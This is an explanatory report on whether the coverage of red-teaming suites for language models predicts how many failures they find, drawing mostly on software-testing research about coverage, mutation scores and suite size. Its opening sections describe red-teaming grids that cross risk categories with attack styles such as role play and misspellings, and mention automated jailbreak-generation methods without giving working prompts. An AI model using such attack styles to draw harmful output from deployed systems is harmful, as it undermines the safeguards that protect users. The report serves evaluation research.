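# Does the coverage of a red-teaming suite predict how many model failures it finds?

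## What does coverage measure, and what would it mean for it to predict failures?

Red-teaming means attacking an AI model to find out what makes it misbehave. Testers write prompts, such as a request for help with a fraud presented as a role play, and record which ones draw a harmful answer. A collection of such prompts is a red-teaming suite. Its coverage is the share of targets on some list that the prompts reach at least once, so a suite that reaches 18 of 24 risk categories has a coverage of 75%.

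Coverage comes from software engineering, where it measures how much of a program the tests run. Many companies require a minimum level, and the US Federal Aviation Administration requires a strict form of coverage for the most critical aircraft software. According to *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014), a major advantage of coverage is that testers can compute it even when every test passes. It is most useful then, because a suite that finds no failures may be weak, or the program may be sound. Evaluators of AI models face the same ambiguity when a red-teaming suite finds no failures, and they would like to know whether suites with higher coverage find more.

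### Tests, faults and failures

A test consists of an input and an expected result, and a test suite is a set of tests for one system. Software engineers keep apart several things that everyday talk lumps together as "bugs". Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Virginia, defines a fault as a defect in the code, an error as the wrong internal state that results when the fault runs, and a failure as wrong behaviour visible from outside. The example in the notes is a function that should count the zeros in a list. In plain steps it looks like this:

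```
1  count = 0
2  for i from 1 to (length of list - 1):
3      if list[i] is 0:
4          add 1 to count
5  return count
```

List positions start at 0, but the loop on line 2 starts at 1. This fault makes the loop skip the first entry.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that a suite runs. Branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that a suite triggers. This program has four branches because it has two decisions with two outcomes each. On line 2 the loop repeats or stops, and on line 3 the entry is zero or it isn't.

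The first test uses the list [4, 6, 0], which runs all five lines and takes all four branches, so its coverage is 100% on either measure. The function correctly returns 1, so the test passes. The second test uses the list [0, 4, 6], which never reaches line 4. It runs 80% of the lines and takes 75% of the branches, and the function returns 0 instead of 1. The test with lower coverage therefore finds a fault that the test with full coverage misses. This toy program shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

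In a language model, a failure is a harmful answer, but the fault behind it is harder to locate because there is no faulty line of code. The fault may be a disposition left over from training that lets hundreds of differently worded prompts elicit harmful answers, in which case hundreds of failures come from one fault.

### The grid

A language model has no list of lines of code for a set of prompts to run through, so red teamers draw up their own list of targets, usually as a grid. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) crosses ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. One language model rewrites prompts to fit a chosen cell, another judges the answers, and the method keeps the prompt that has drawn the most unsafe answer so far for each of the 100 cells. *RainbowPlus* (2025) uses the same two dimensions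 but keeps several prompts per cell. *CART* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026), from Microsoft Research, crosses 12 risk categories with nine model capabilities, such as factuality or tool use, and has a separate list of 12 attack strategies.

Somebody has to choose these lists, and the choice moves the figure a great deal. With one cell per prompt, a suite of 100 prompts can reach at most 93% of the 108 cells in the Microsoft grid. Cross the strategies in as a third dimension and there are 1,296 cells, of which the same suite can reach 8%. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted 507 types of attack into a grid of four attack targets by six techniques and checked which cells three well-known benchmarks test. They found at most six of 24, or 25%. By their own counts, however, those six cells hold 409 of the 507 attack types, about 81%. (The benchmarks do not try all 409,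 so 81% is a ceiling.)

A cell can also be partly tested, whereas a line of code either runs or does not. A suite gets credit for the whole of a cell such as "fraud by role play" after trying one of the endless possible prompts in it.

Some recent papers use "coverage" to describe the failures that red-teaming has already found, so their measures cannot be used to predict failures. *AutoPI* (2026), which studies instructions that attackers hide in the material an AI agent reads, measures coverage as the share of attack techniques that succeed at least once. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) defines it by the risks that a red-teaming system identifies across policy categories, and notes that a higher value can mean either a better method or a less safe model. Below, a cell counts as covered once a prompt falls in it, whatever the model answers.

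### Three uses of a coverage figure

Groce and colleagues list five questions that testers want to answer, including whether they can stop testing and which tests they should add. Testers use coverage in three different ways to answer these questions.

One use of coverage is to find what nobody has tested. The standard example is a bug in Apple's iOS, in which a duplicated line made the program skip a security check on a certificate. No test could execute that check, so a coverage report would have shown it as a line that never runs. Groce and colleagues suspect that a busy team might still have dismissed the gap as a case that is hard to test. Other faults leave no gap in coverage. Tests can repeatedly run every line around Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that let outsiders read private memory, without exposing it.

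Coverage can also guide the choice of the next test. Samvelyan and colleagues steer new prompts towards cells where the attacks are still weak. Zhang and colleagues scan every risk category once, then favour those that have produced failures or had few tests. For every model with a baseline, their system found more failures than replaying stored prompts did. But the system also rewrites its prompts and learns from the answers, so the result is evidence for adaptive testing as a whole and does not isolate the effect of coverage.

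The third use of coverage is prediction, which is the one this report examines. If coverage predicts failures, someone who knows only the coverage of two finished suites can estimate which will find more failures and roughly how many more. Coverage can serve the other two uses well without predicting failures. For example, a grid can remind testers to try something new even if the percentage of it they cover predicts nothing. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) makes a similar distinction for program code. It recommends coverage for finding under-tested parts of a program but advises against using it as a quality target.

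Groce and colleagues formulate the predictive claim as the Strong Coverage Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, for realistic programs, suites and faults, coverage correlates at least moderately with fault detection, and that this correlation does not come from a trivial factor such as suite size.

### Reaching a fault is not enough

Coverage might predict how many failures a suite finds because higher coverage leaves fewer areas untested. A software test suite cannot find a fault in code it never runs, and a red-teaming suite with no prompts about self-harm will find a harmful answer about self-harm only by accident.

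This implies only that reaching the fault is necessary. Praphamontripong lists four conditions for observing a failure: the test must reach the fault, the fault must put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state must spread to the output, and the tester must look at the part of the output that is wrong. The list [4, 6, 0] meets only the first two. The loop counter starts at the wrong value, but the skipped entry is a 4, so the count is still correct.

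*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) measured how often test runs that execute a fault go on to fail. The study put more than 43,000 small artificial faults, known as mutants, into ten Java projects and followed 1.1 million test runs, each of which executed one of the faults. Between 22.0% and 67.2% of those runs failed, depending on the project. In the project with the lowest rate, about three quarters of the runs ended with a wrong state that the test code could have inspected, but mostly the tests did not check it. So even when a run covers a fault, it still passes about a third of the time or more. These rates are for single runs. A suite that executes a fault many times has more chances to detect it, which is a reason to care about depth as well as breadth.

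Red-teaming has the same steps in a looser form. The prompt must fall in an area where the model is weak, its wording must trigger the weakness, and a judge, usually another language model, must recognise the answer as harmful. Zhang and colleagues had seven models score the same stored prompts and answers from one target model. The measured failure rate ranged from 0% to 5.5% depending on the judge, even though coverage was identical.

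### Fifty prompts, spread or concentrated

Suppose a red team works with ten risk categories and five attack styles, which gives 50 cells. Suite A has one prompt in each cell, for a coverage of 100%. Suite B also has 50 prompts, but has five in each of ten cells, for a coverage of 20%. Assume each cell has its own failure rate, the chance that a prompt in it draws a harmful answer, and that prompts succeed or fail independently. The table gives the expected number of failures and the expected number of cells with at least one failure, under four distributions of these rates.

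| Failure rate in B's ten cells | Failure rate in the other forty | Failures, A | Failures, B | Cells with a failure, A | Cells with a failure, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 4.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1% | 3.4 | 15.0 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 13.0 | 45.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

A finds about four times as many failures as B when the model's weak spots lie mostly outside B's ten cells, and B finds about four times as many as A when they lie inside. A's expected number of failures is 50 times the average failure rate over the whole grid, and B's is 50 times the average over its own ten cells. Coverage doesn't appear in either formula, and B should find more failures than A whenever its cells have a higher average failure rate than the grid as a whole.

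If B's designers had chosen their ten cells at random, the two suites would find the same number of failures on average, whatever the distribution, though B's result would vary more from draw to draw. If failures in the same cell count as one problem, five hits in a cell count no more than one, and A does at least as well on average as a B with randomly chosen cells. The advantage of breadth therefore depends on how one counts. The last row of the table also shows this, since B has more than three times as many failures but A has more cells with a failure. Designers seldom choose cells at random, however, and if they know from earlier tests where a model is weak, that knowledge can outweigh the lost coverage.

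The example favors A in one way, because it treats all prompts in a cell as equally good. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measurement, compares 50 red-teamers who spend an hour each across many kinds of attack with five experts who spend ten hours each on a single kind. Both plans take 50 hours and neither is better in general, but the experts build elaborate attacks over several turns that an hour's work would not produce.

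### Correlation, and holding size constant

Comparing two suites gives only anecdotal evidence, so researchers build hundreds or thousands of suites, record the coverage of each and the number of faults it detects, and compute a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the relationship between coverage and faults detected follows a straight line. Kendall's tau uses only how the suites rank on each measure. A pair of suites is concordant if the suite with higher coverage also finds more faults, and discordant if it finds fewer. Ignoring ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

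A tau of 0.30 thus means that the suite with more coverage is the better one in 65% of pairs and the worse one in 35%. Groce and colleagues call that a moderate correlation, but on the scale that Inozemtseva and Holmes use, anything under 0.4 is low. Because papers can label the same value differently, the number is more informative than the label.

Suite size complicates all such figures. As Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) observe in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, adding a test to a suite can never lower its coverage or the number of faults it detects, so both tend to rise with size. Suppose prompts are scattered at random over the earlier grid of 50 cells, with a failure rate of 10% in every cell. Suites of ten prompts cover about 18% of the cells and find one failure on average, while suites of 100 cover about 87%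 and find ten. Pooling the two sizes would produce a strong correlation between coverage and failures found. Yet among suites of ten prompts, those that cover more cells find no more failures on average than the rest.

Controlling for suite size means removing this effect. The most direct way is to compare only suites with the same number of tests, as with A and B above, and compute a separate correlation for each size. Another is to include size alongside coverage in a statistical model. Any correlation that remains shows what coverage adds to a count of the tests. If none remains, the count is the better choice because it takes less work to measure. Size is a proxy for the effort a suite takes, and sometimes a poor one, since an attack over ten turns takes more work than a single question. Chen and colleagues go further and reject fixing size in these experiments.

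## Does code coverage predict bug detection among suites of equal size?

To find out, researchers need a program with many known faults, so that they can count how many each suite detects. Real programs seldom have many known faults. Developers may have documented a few dozen bugs in a given version, and nobody knows how many others it contains. Most studies therefore use mutation testing, in which researchers plant faults in the program.

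### Planting faults

A mutation tool makes thousands of copies of a program and changes one small thing in each, for instance by swapping "less than" for "greater than", altering a constant or deleting a statement. It then runs the test suite on each changed copy, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected, or "killed", that mutant. A suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

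*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on the subject, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
1  if a < b:
2      return a
3  return b
```

The notes give three mutants of the function. One reverses the comparison to a > b. Another drops the first two lines, so that the function always returns b. The third replaces "less than" with "less than or equal to". No input can expose this one, because the two versions take different branches only when a equals b, and then both return the same number. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and try to leave it out of the score.

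That leaves two mutants to detect. A test with a = 1 and b = 2 kills both. A test with a = 2 and b = 1 kills the reversed comparison but misses the deletion, since b is the right answer. Each test runs two of the three lines, so both have 67% coverage, but the first has a mutation score of 100% and the second 50%.

Mutation scores take a lot of computation because the suite may have to run again for every mutant. If coverage predicted them well, testers could measure coverage once and skip the mutant runs.

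### 31,000 random suites

Inozemtseva and Holmes ran the largest experiment on this question as of 2014. They used five open-source Java programs: Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents; the Closure compiler; the HSQLDB database; the charting library JFreeChart; and the date library Joda Time. The programs range from about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, and their developers had written between 628 and 7,947 tests for each. From each program's tests, the researchers drew 1,000 random suites at each size of 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tests, leaving out sizes for which the program had too few tests. This gave them 31,000 suites in total.

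The study measured each suite's statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition coverage. Modified condition coverage requires more tests for compound conditions such as "a and b", and resembles the form that regulators require for aircraft software. A mutation tool generated between 9,552 and 50,302 mutants per program.

They also scored each suite in two ways. The raw score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants in the program. The normalised score divides the mutants killed by the number of mutants in the lines the suite runs. The table gives Kendall's tau between statement coverage and each score when suites of all sizes are pooled.

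| Program | Tau with raw score | Tau with normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Comparing only suites of the same size always lowered the correlation, but by very different amounts. For Joda Time it fell from 0.80–0.85 to about zero, so of two suites with the same number of tests, the one with more coverage was no more likely to be better. The correlation for Closure fell similarly on the normalised score. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Even at 0.46, the suite with more coverage is the better one in nearly three quarters of pairs. Across the five programs, the correlations at fixed size were generally low for the normalised score and moderate for the raw score.

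Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that much of the apparent link between coverage and bug detection exists because suites with high coverage contain more tests, so they advised against coverage targets. The kind of coverage made little difference, since the three kinds ranked the suites almost identically (tau of about 0.92 between any two). They inferred that the aircraft rule may raise costs without necessarily improving quality. Their data don't establish this, because the rule concerns suites with full coverage and their random suites rarely had very high coverage of any kind.

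### Breadth and depth

How to read this result depends heavily on which score is used. Inozemtseva and Holmes give an example in which suite A covers 50% of the code and kills 80% of the mutants it covers, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly over the code, A kills 40% of all mutants and B kills 42%, so B finds more faults even though A has the higher normalised score. Inozemtseva and Holmes describe the raw score as a measure of breadth and the normalised score as a measure of depth.

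Coverage measures breadth, so dividing by the number of covered mutants removes the main thing coverage could contribute. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage*, Gopinath's 2015 reply, illustrates this with an extreme case. If tests killed every mutant they reached, every suite would have a normalised score of 1 whatever its coverage, so the two could not correlate, even though broader suites would kill more mutants. The HSQLDB data show a milder version. Its larger suites ran a lot of code without detecting many of the mutants in it, which produced the negative value in the table, but they still killed more mutants in total.

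The raw score is the right measure for predicting which of two suites will find more faults. At equal size, its correlation with coverage was usually moderate, so the experiment is weaker evidence against coverage than the paper's title suggests. However, Gopinath overstates this point by replying that the correlation drops at equal size only with the normalised score. It drops with both scores, and for Joda Time it fell to about zero with either.

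Nobody can check tens of thousands of mutants by hand, so Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent, meaning that it behaves the same as the original program. This removed between 0.4% of the mutants (HSQLDB) and 35% (Apache POI). Some of those were surely real faults that the developers' tests were too weak to catch, or that were in code no test runs. The developers' suite for Apache POI doesn't run a third of the statements. The experiment therefore measures what share of the mutants caught by the full suite a random subset of its tests also catches. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that leaving out the other mutants could bias the results, for example if developers test for some kinds of mistake more often than others. A red-teaming study has the same problem if it treats the failures its own prompts have found as the complete list.

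The HSQLDB numbers are also odd because the developers' suite runs only 27% of the program's statements but detects 99.6% of its mutants. Either nearly all the mutants were in that 27%, or the coverage tool and the mutation tool were measuring different code. I would not put much weight on HSQLDB as evidence for or against coverage predicting bug detection.

### What earlier experiments found

Some studies before 2014 found a link between coverage and fault detection that was independent of suite size. Inozemtseva and Holmes tabulate twelve earlier studies, most of which also drew many suites from a pool and counted the faults each one detected. Eight of the twelve found some link of this kind for at least one type of coverage.

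The relationship between coverage and bug detection was often far from linear. Frankl, Weiss and Hu (1997) studied programs of at most 78 lines and found that detection did not improve until coverage reached 80%, and improved only slightly after that. Briand and Pfahl (1999) found no link independent of size for any of four types of coverage. Nearly all the programs were small, with none above 5,905 lines until Gligoric and colleagues included four large ones in 2013. In those four, which had handwritten tests, the correlation between suite size alone and mutation score ranged from 0.585 to 0.958. In their small programs, which had automatically generated tests, size predicted the score fairly poorly, so results for one kind of test may not hold for another.

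Inozemtseva and Holmes concede that they could have missed a benefit that appears only at very high coverage, but argue that it would be useless to most developers, who never reach that level. Their argument is reasonable for large programs but applies poorly to red-teaming grids, because 100 well-aimed prompts can completely cover a grid of 100 cells.

### One suite per project

*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), presented at the same conference, reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers started with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests. Many of these would not build, took more than an hour to analyse or failed their own tests, which left 232 projects with both a statement coverage figure and a mutation score. Each project supplied one data point, the coverage and mutation score of the suite its developers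 had written. The researchers then did the same for 217 projects with suites from Randoop, a program that writes tests automatically.

Statement coverage predicted the mutation score better than branch or path coverage did. For the developers' suites, tau was 0.82 and R², the share of the variation a model explains, was 0.94. For the generated suites, the figures were 0.54 and 0.72. Neither project size nor code complexity improved the prediction. Suite size didn't either, except in the model based on branch coverage, where it had a clear effect.

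The R² of 0.94 somewhat overstates how well coverage predicts mutant detection. Gopinath and colleagues forced their fitted line through zero, which is reasonable because a suite that runs no code detects no mutants. But statistical software usually calculates R² for such a line by comparing it with a model that predicts zero for every project, which is easy to outperform. Tau does not have this problem. Among the 41 projects whose developers' suites covered at least 80% of statements, R² stayed at 0.95 while tau fell to 0.46. Coverage very clearly separated well-tested projects from poorly tested ones, but it ranked the well-tested ones much less reliably.

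Gopinath and colleagues show that part of the relationship follows from arithmetic. Suppose a program has n lines with k mutants in each, and a suite covers a share c of the lines. The suite reaches c × n × k of the n × k mutants. If it kills every mutant it reaches, its mutation score is c. In practice, suites fail to kill some of the mutants they reach, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.87 instead of 1. Inozemtseva and Holmes's normalised score removes this part of the relationship.

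The two studies also differ in that one compares projects and the other compares random suites of equal size from the same program. Coverage varies enormously across projects. A project whose tests run 10% of its code cannot catch many mutants, while one whose tests run 90% probably will. Random suites of 100 tests from one program are likely to differ much less in coverage, so it matters more which particular tests they contain. If ten projects ranged in coverage from 10% to 100%, coverage would still correlate almost perfectly with detection across them, even if small differences in coverage between suites of equal size had no effect on detection within each project.

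Two hundred tests may also be exhaustive for a small library but far too few for a compiler, so the number of tests can be uninformative across projects and still matter a great deal within one. Inozemtseva and Holmes caution that when a statistical model already includes coverage, a variable correlated with coverage will seem to explain less than it would alone.

Gopinath and colleagues defend their design by arguing that developers usually have one suite and want to know whether it needs more work, whereas researchers compare many suites for the same program. In red-teaming, a company deciding whether its only suite needs more prompts is in the developers' position. But an evaluator choosing between two suites of 500 prompts for the same model needs the comparison within one program, where the evidence that coverage predicts bug detection is weaker.

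### Do mutants behave like real bugs?

Both studies count killed mutants, so their value depends on whether suites that kill more mutants also catch more real bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes relied partly on Andrews and colleagues (2005), who concluded that mutants resemble real faults. But only one of the eight programs in the 2005 study contained real faults, 38 in total.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used a much larger collection of 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. The team, which included Inozemtseva and Holmes, isolated the bugs from the programs' version histories and built 480 pairs of suites from the developers' tests. The suites in each pair differed by one new or strengthened test that exposed one of the bugs. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the suite that catches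 the bug should also kill more mutants than its partner, and it did in 362 pairs (75%).

Adding a test that exposed a real bug raised statement coverage in only 222 of the same 480 pairs. Coverage did not change in the other 258, but the mutation score rose in 153 of them. The developers' suites already had high coverage of the classes in question, though, which left little new code for another test to reach. In a poorly tested program, bug-revealing tests would presumably raise coverage more often.

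Mutants did not represent every bug. For 27% of the bugs, the test that exposed the bug killed no additional mutant. Just and colleagues thought that better mutation tools could produce suitable mutants for some of these bugs, but they saw no suitable kind of mutant for 17% of all bugs. Most of that 17% were wrong algorithms, which a mutant does not reproduce because it is a single small edit.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 suites automatically. The mutation score mostly correlated moderately or strongly with catching the real bug, and in four of the five programs this correlation was significantly stronger than the one for statement coverage. When they counted only mutants that both suites in a comparison covered, the suites that caught a bug still tended to kill more mutants. They did not control for the number of tests.

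*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) compared mutation scores with the detection of real bugs, both across suites of mixed sizes and among suites of equal size. The study reused 231 of the Java bugs and added 68 bugs from four C programs. For each bug, the researchers pooled the developers' tests with generated ones and drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool. Most correlations between mutation score and bug detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75 when sizes were mixed, but dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed. Chen and colleagues consider the fixed-size comparison statistically misleading, a dispute similar to the earlier one over coverage and mutants.

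Papadakis and colleagues also used the same data to compare the top tenth of suites by mutation score at each size with all suites of that size. The top tenth caught the bug more often, by an average of 11% for the Java bugs and 46% for the C bugs. These averages overstate the typical gain because they include only the bugs with a statistically significant improvement, which were 138 of 231 in Java and 59 of 68 in C. Still, the highest-scoring suites can be usefully better even when the correlation is weak, because the correlation also reflects the many middling suites whose scores differ for reasons unrelated to the bug.

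A measure can be poor at ranking two average suites and still be worth maximising. Papadakis and colleagues showed this for the mutation score, not for coverage, so their result isn't evidence that coverage is a useful target. But it does mean that a weak correlation between coverage and detection isn't enough to rule coverage out as a target.

Their results also weaken inferences from mutants to real bugs. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant behaved almost identically to the bug, but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total, and the mutation score averages over all mutants. Coverage could therefore correlate moderately with the mutation score, and the mutation score could correlate weakly with bug detection, even if coverage didn't predict bug detection at all.

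### Bugs that developers fixed later

Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues (2016), in *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?*, used real bugs and existing tests rather than planted faults and random suites. They took 49 open-source Java projects as they stood on 1 December 2014 and recorded which parts of the code the tests ran. They then counted later bug fixes to each part, stopping at the first change of any other kind because the old tests might no longer apply after it.

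The study avoids the problem of suite size by comparing pieces of code rather than suites. Ahmed and colleagues argue that size alone cannot explain why the statements a suite runs would later need fewer fixes than the statements it doesn't run.

Statements that the tests ran had an average of 0.68 later fixes, compared with 1.20 for statements they did not run. For methods, the named blocks of code in a Java class, the averages were 0.40 and 0.87 fixes per line. Yet the correlation between coverage and later fixes was weak, at −0.11 for statements and −0.14 for methods. Each statement is either covered or not, so the −0.11 and the difference between 1.20 and 0.68 describe the same relationship. The correlation is small because the number of fixes varies widely among both covered and uncovered statements.

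Once a method was partly covered, covering more of it made little difference to how many fixes it later needed. Methods with at least a quarter of their statements covered had 0.40 later fixes per line, and fully covered methods had 0.46. Whether the tests had touched the method at all did matter. If red-teaming grids work the same way, a cell with no prompts is a warning sign, but a finer coverage percentage may not capture the differences between two suites that each try every risk category.

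The pattern reversed for whole classes. Fully covered classes had 0.90 later fixes per line, while classes without full coverage had 0.24. Ahmed and colleagues call this strange and do not explain it. They also identified fixes unreliably, using a program trained to classify changes from developers' descriptions. In trials it recognised only 43% of the bug fixes, and 37% of the changes it labelled as fixes were something else. If these errors are equally common in covered and uncovered code, they would mostly make the difference between the two look smaller.

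No one assigned tests to code at random, either. Programmers who write tests for a piece of code may also write the code more carefully. That code would then need fewer fixes even if the tests never caught anything. Coverage would still predict where bugs turn up, but adding tests just to raise coverage would not reduce them.

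## Is it right to hold suite size constant?

Inozemtseva and Holmes attributed much of the correlation between coverage and mutation score to suite size, and Papadakis and colleagues did the same for the correlation between mutation scores and real bugs. Papadakis's team called size a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them rise together even if neither affects the other. Chen and colleagues argue that size is not a confounder and that experimenters should not set it at all. Their team includes Gopinath, Just and Holmes himself, so the criticism comes partly from people who had run the disputed experiments.

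### Nobody writes tests to reach a number

Chen and colleagues object that no developer builds a suite by picking a number and drawing that many tests at random, as those experiments did. Nobody can know in advance whether a program needs ten tests or 1,000. Developers write tests to try out a new feature, reproduce a bug or raise coverage, and the number of tests is a by-product.

Tools that write tests don't draw them at random either. Randoop, which Gopinath's team used in 2014, builds longer tests from shorter ones that ran properly, avoids sequences that proved invalid and discards redundant tests. EvoSuite, another Java tool, evolves its tests towards higher coverage and prefers the shorter of two equally good ones. In both tools, each new test depends on earlier ones, unlike in a random draw.

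It is also unclear what counts as one test. A test may execute anywhere from a handful of instructions to millions. A programmer can merge a suite into one test or split it into many without changing how long it takes to run. In the study by Just's team, developers exposing a bug were as likely to strengthen an existing test, which leaves the count unchanged, as to add a new one. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring testing effort directly, as running time or as the budget a tool gets for writing tests.

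The size effect may come from the way researchers build suites. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found little sign of a size effect among suites that language models had written for single methods. They suspect that the effect appeared in earlier studies because those suites were drawn from a project-wide pool.

These objections carry less weight for red-teaming. Red teams often have a budget of prompts or queries, and two single-turn prompts usually differ less in the time and effort they take than a test of one function and a test of a whole program. An experiment also doesn't have to imitate practice to be useful. An evaluator choosing between two suites of 500 prompts is comparing suites of equal size, however that size was chosen. Applying the result to practice is a harder problem, because random suites differ in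 coverage by luck, while two red teams' suites may differ because one team thought harder about what to try.

### A ceiling on the correlation

The statistical objection is that Papadakis and colleagues correlated a mutation score, which can take many values, with a yes/no outcome. They analysed one bug at a time, and each suite either detected it or missed it. A straight line fits a yes/no outcome badly, so Pearson's r generally stays below 1 even when the score perfectly separates the suites that detect the bug from those that miss it.

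The best possible case shows how far below. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every suite with a score above some cutoff z detects the bug, and every suite below it misses. Let p be the share of suites above the cutoff. The covariance between score and outcome then equals the height of the bell curve at z, which is exp(−z²/2) / √(2π). Dividing by the standard deviation of the outcome, √(p(1−p)), gives the highest correlation possible:

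```
r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2π · p(1−p))
```

If half the suites detect the bug, p is 0.5, z is 0 and r_max is 0.80. If only a tenth detect it, or all but a tenth, r_max is 0.58. r_max keeps falling as p approaches 0 or 1. A correlation of 0.58 is usually called moderate, but here it would mean that the score perfectly separates the suites that detect the bug from those that don't.

The size of the suites determines p. Take a pool of N tests, K of which detect the bug, and draw n of them at random. The suite detects the bug if it contains at least one of the K tests, and the probability of that is

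```
p = 1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

Chen and colleagues work through Closure-100, a bug in the Closure compiler. Of the 6,068 tests in its pool, 23 detect the bug. A suite with 10% of the pool has about a 0.9 probability of omitting any given test, and about a 0.9^23, or 0.09, probability of omitting all 23. That makes p 0.91 and r_max 0.56. The observed correlation between mutation score and detection was 0.31, or about 55% of r_max.

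Chen and colleagues also report the observed correlation at three other sizes. The table shows all four correlations next to the values from the two formulas.

| Suite size, as a share of the pool | Chance of detecting the bug (p) | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation | Observed as a share of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 59% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 55% |
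| 15% | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 55% |

The observed correlation falls by almost three quarters between the smallest and the largest suites, but it stays at between 55% and 59% of the ceiling. Nearly all of the fall therefore comes from the bug becoming easy to catch. (Chen and colleagues caution that dividing by the ceiling has no statistical guarantees, since the true ceiling depends on the exact distribution of scores.)

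But the ceiling doesn't explain everything. When Chen and colleagues let suite size vary between 0 and 20% of the pool, 78% of the suites detected Closure-100 and the correlation was 0.70. The formula gives a ceiling of about 0.71 for that detection rate. This figure is rough because scores from suites of mixed sizes probably don't follow a bell curve. Still, 0.70 is much closer to its ceiling than any of the fixed-size correlations are to theirs, so mixing sizes did strengthen the relationship for this bug, as Papadakis and colleagues maintained.

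Closure-100 is not unusual. At 11 of the 20 suite sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used, most of the 231 Java bugs had a p below 0.1 or above 0.9. Even when suites contained 10% of the pool, 15% of the bugs had a ceiling under 0.1. The ceilings also differ greatly from bug to bug, so a median correlation across bugs mixes figures on different scales.

Practically every suite containing at least 5% of the pool detected two other bugs, Chart-24 and Math-6. When all suites detected a bug, Chen and colleagues recorded the correlation as zero. Such a zero is not evidence that the mutation score is a bad measure, because there were no misses to predict. However, nobody needs a score to predict the detection of a bug that every suite finds. A study of prediction has to use bugs that some suites detect and others miss.

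### When fixing size raises the correlation

Lang-51, a bug in the Apache Commons Lang library that only one test in its pool detects, shows the opposite pattern. The correlation between mutation score and detection was 0.39 when suite sizes varied between 0 and 20% of the pool. It was 0.57, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.70 at fixed sizes of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against the confounding theory, because if that theory were right, fixing size should weaken the correlation for every bug. They attribute the rise to the ceiling. When only one test detects a bug, p equals the suite's share of the pool, so the ceiling increases with suite size until suites contain half the pool. The mixed sample includes many small suites, for which the ceiling is low.

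That can be only part of the explanation, because even the 5% suites had a much higher correlation than the mixed sample. Mixing sizes probably also lowers the correlation by adding noise. Large suites kill many more mutants than small ones, but most of those mutants are unrelated to whether the suite contains the one test that detects the fault. Fixing size removes this irrelevant variation. If so, Lang-51 does not rule out confounding, because a common cause can raise a correlation while the extra variation it brings lowers it, and the net effect may go either way. The change in correlation therefore can't be used to measure confounding. Lang-51 also contradicts the same paper's claim that controlling for size will necessarily weaken the correlation between detection and a criterion closely tied to size.

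The ceiling formula also fails for Lang-51. It gives maximum correlations of 0.47 and 0.58 for suites of 5% and 10%, but the observed correlations are higher. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, and these presumably were not. If the detecting test also kills mutants that no other test kills, the suites that contain it form a high-scoring group and the rest form a low-scoring group, and r can exceed the formula's maximum. Chen and colleagues' upper limit of 0.8 for this kind of correlation also holds only for normal scores.

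Papadakis and colleagues also used Kendall's tau, whose maximum does not depend on the shape of the score distribution. With the usual correction for ties, and when no two suites have the same score, the maximum is √(2p(1−p)), where p is the proportion of suites that detect the bug. This is 0.71 when half the suites detect the bug and 0.42 when a tenth do.

### Which studies the argument reaches

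The ceiling applies to studies that record only whether each suite detected one particular fault. It doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who correlated coverage with the share of thousands of mutants that each suite killed. That share can take many values, so a perfect linear correlation is possible. The same holds for a red-teaming study that counts failures, but the ceiling would apply to one that recorded only whether each suite uncovered a particular jailbreak.

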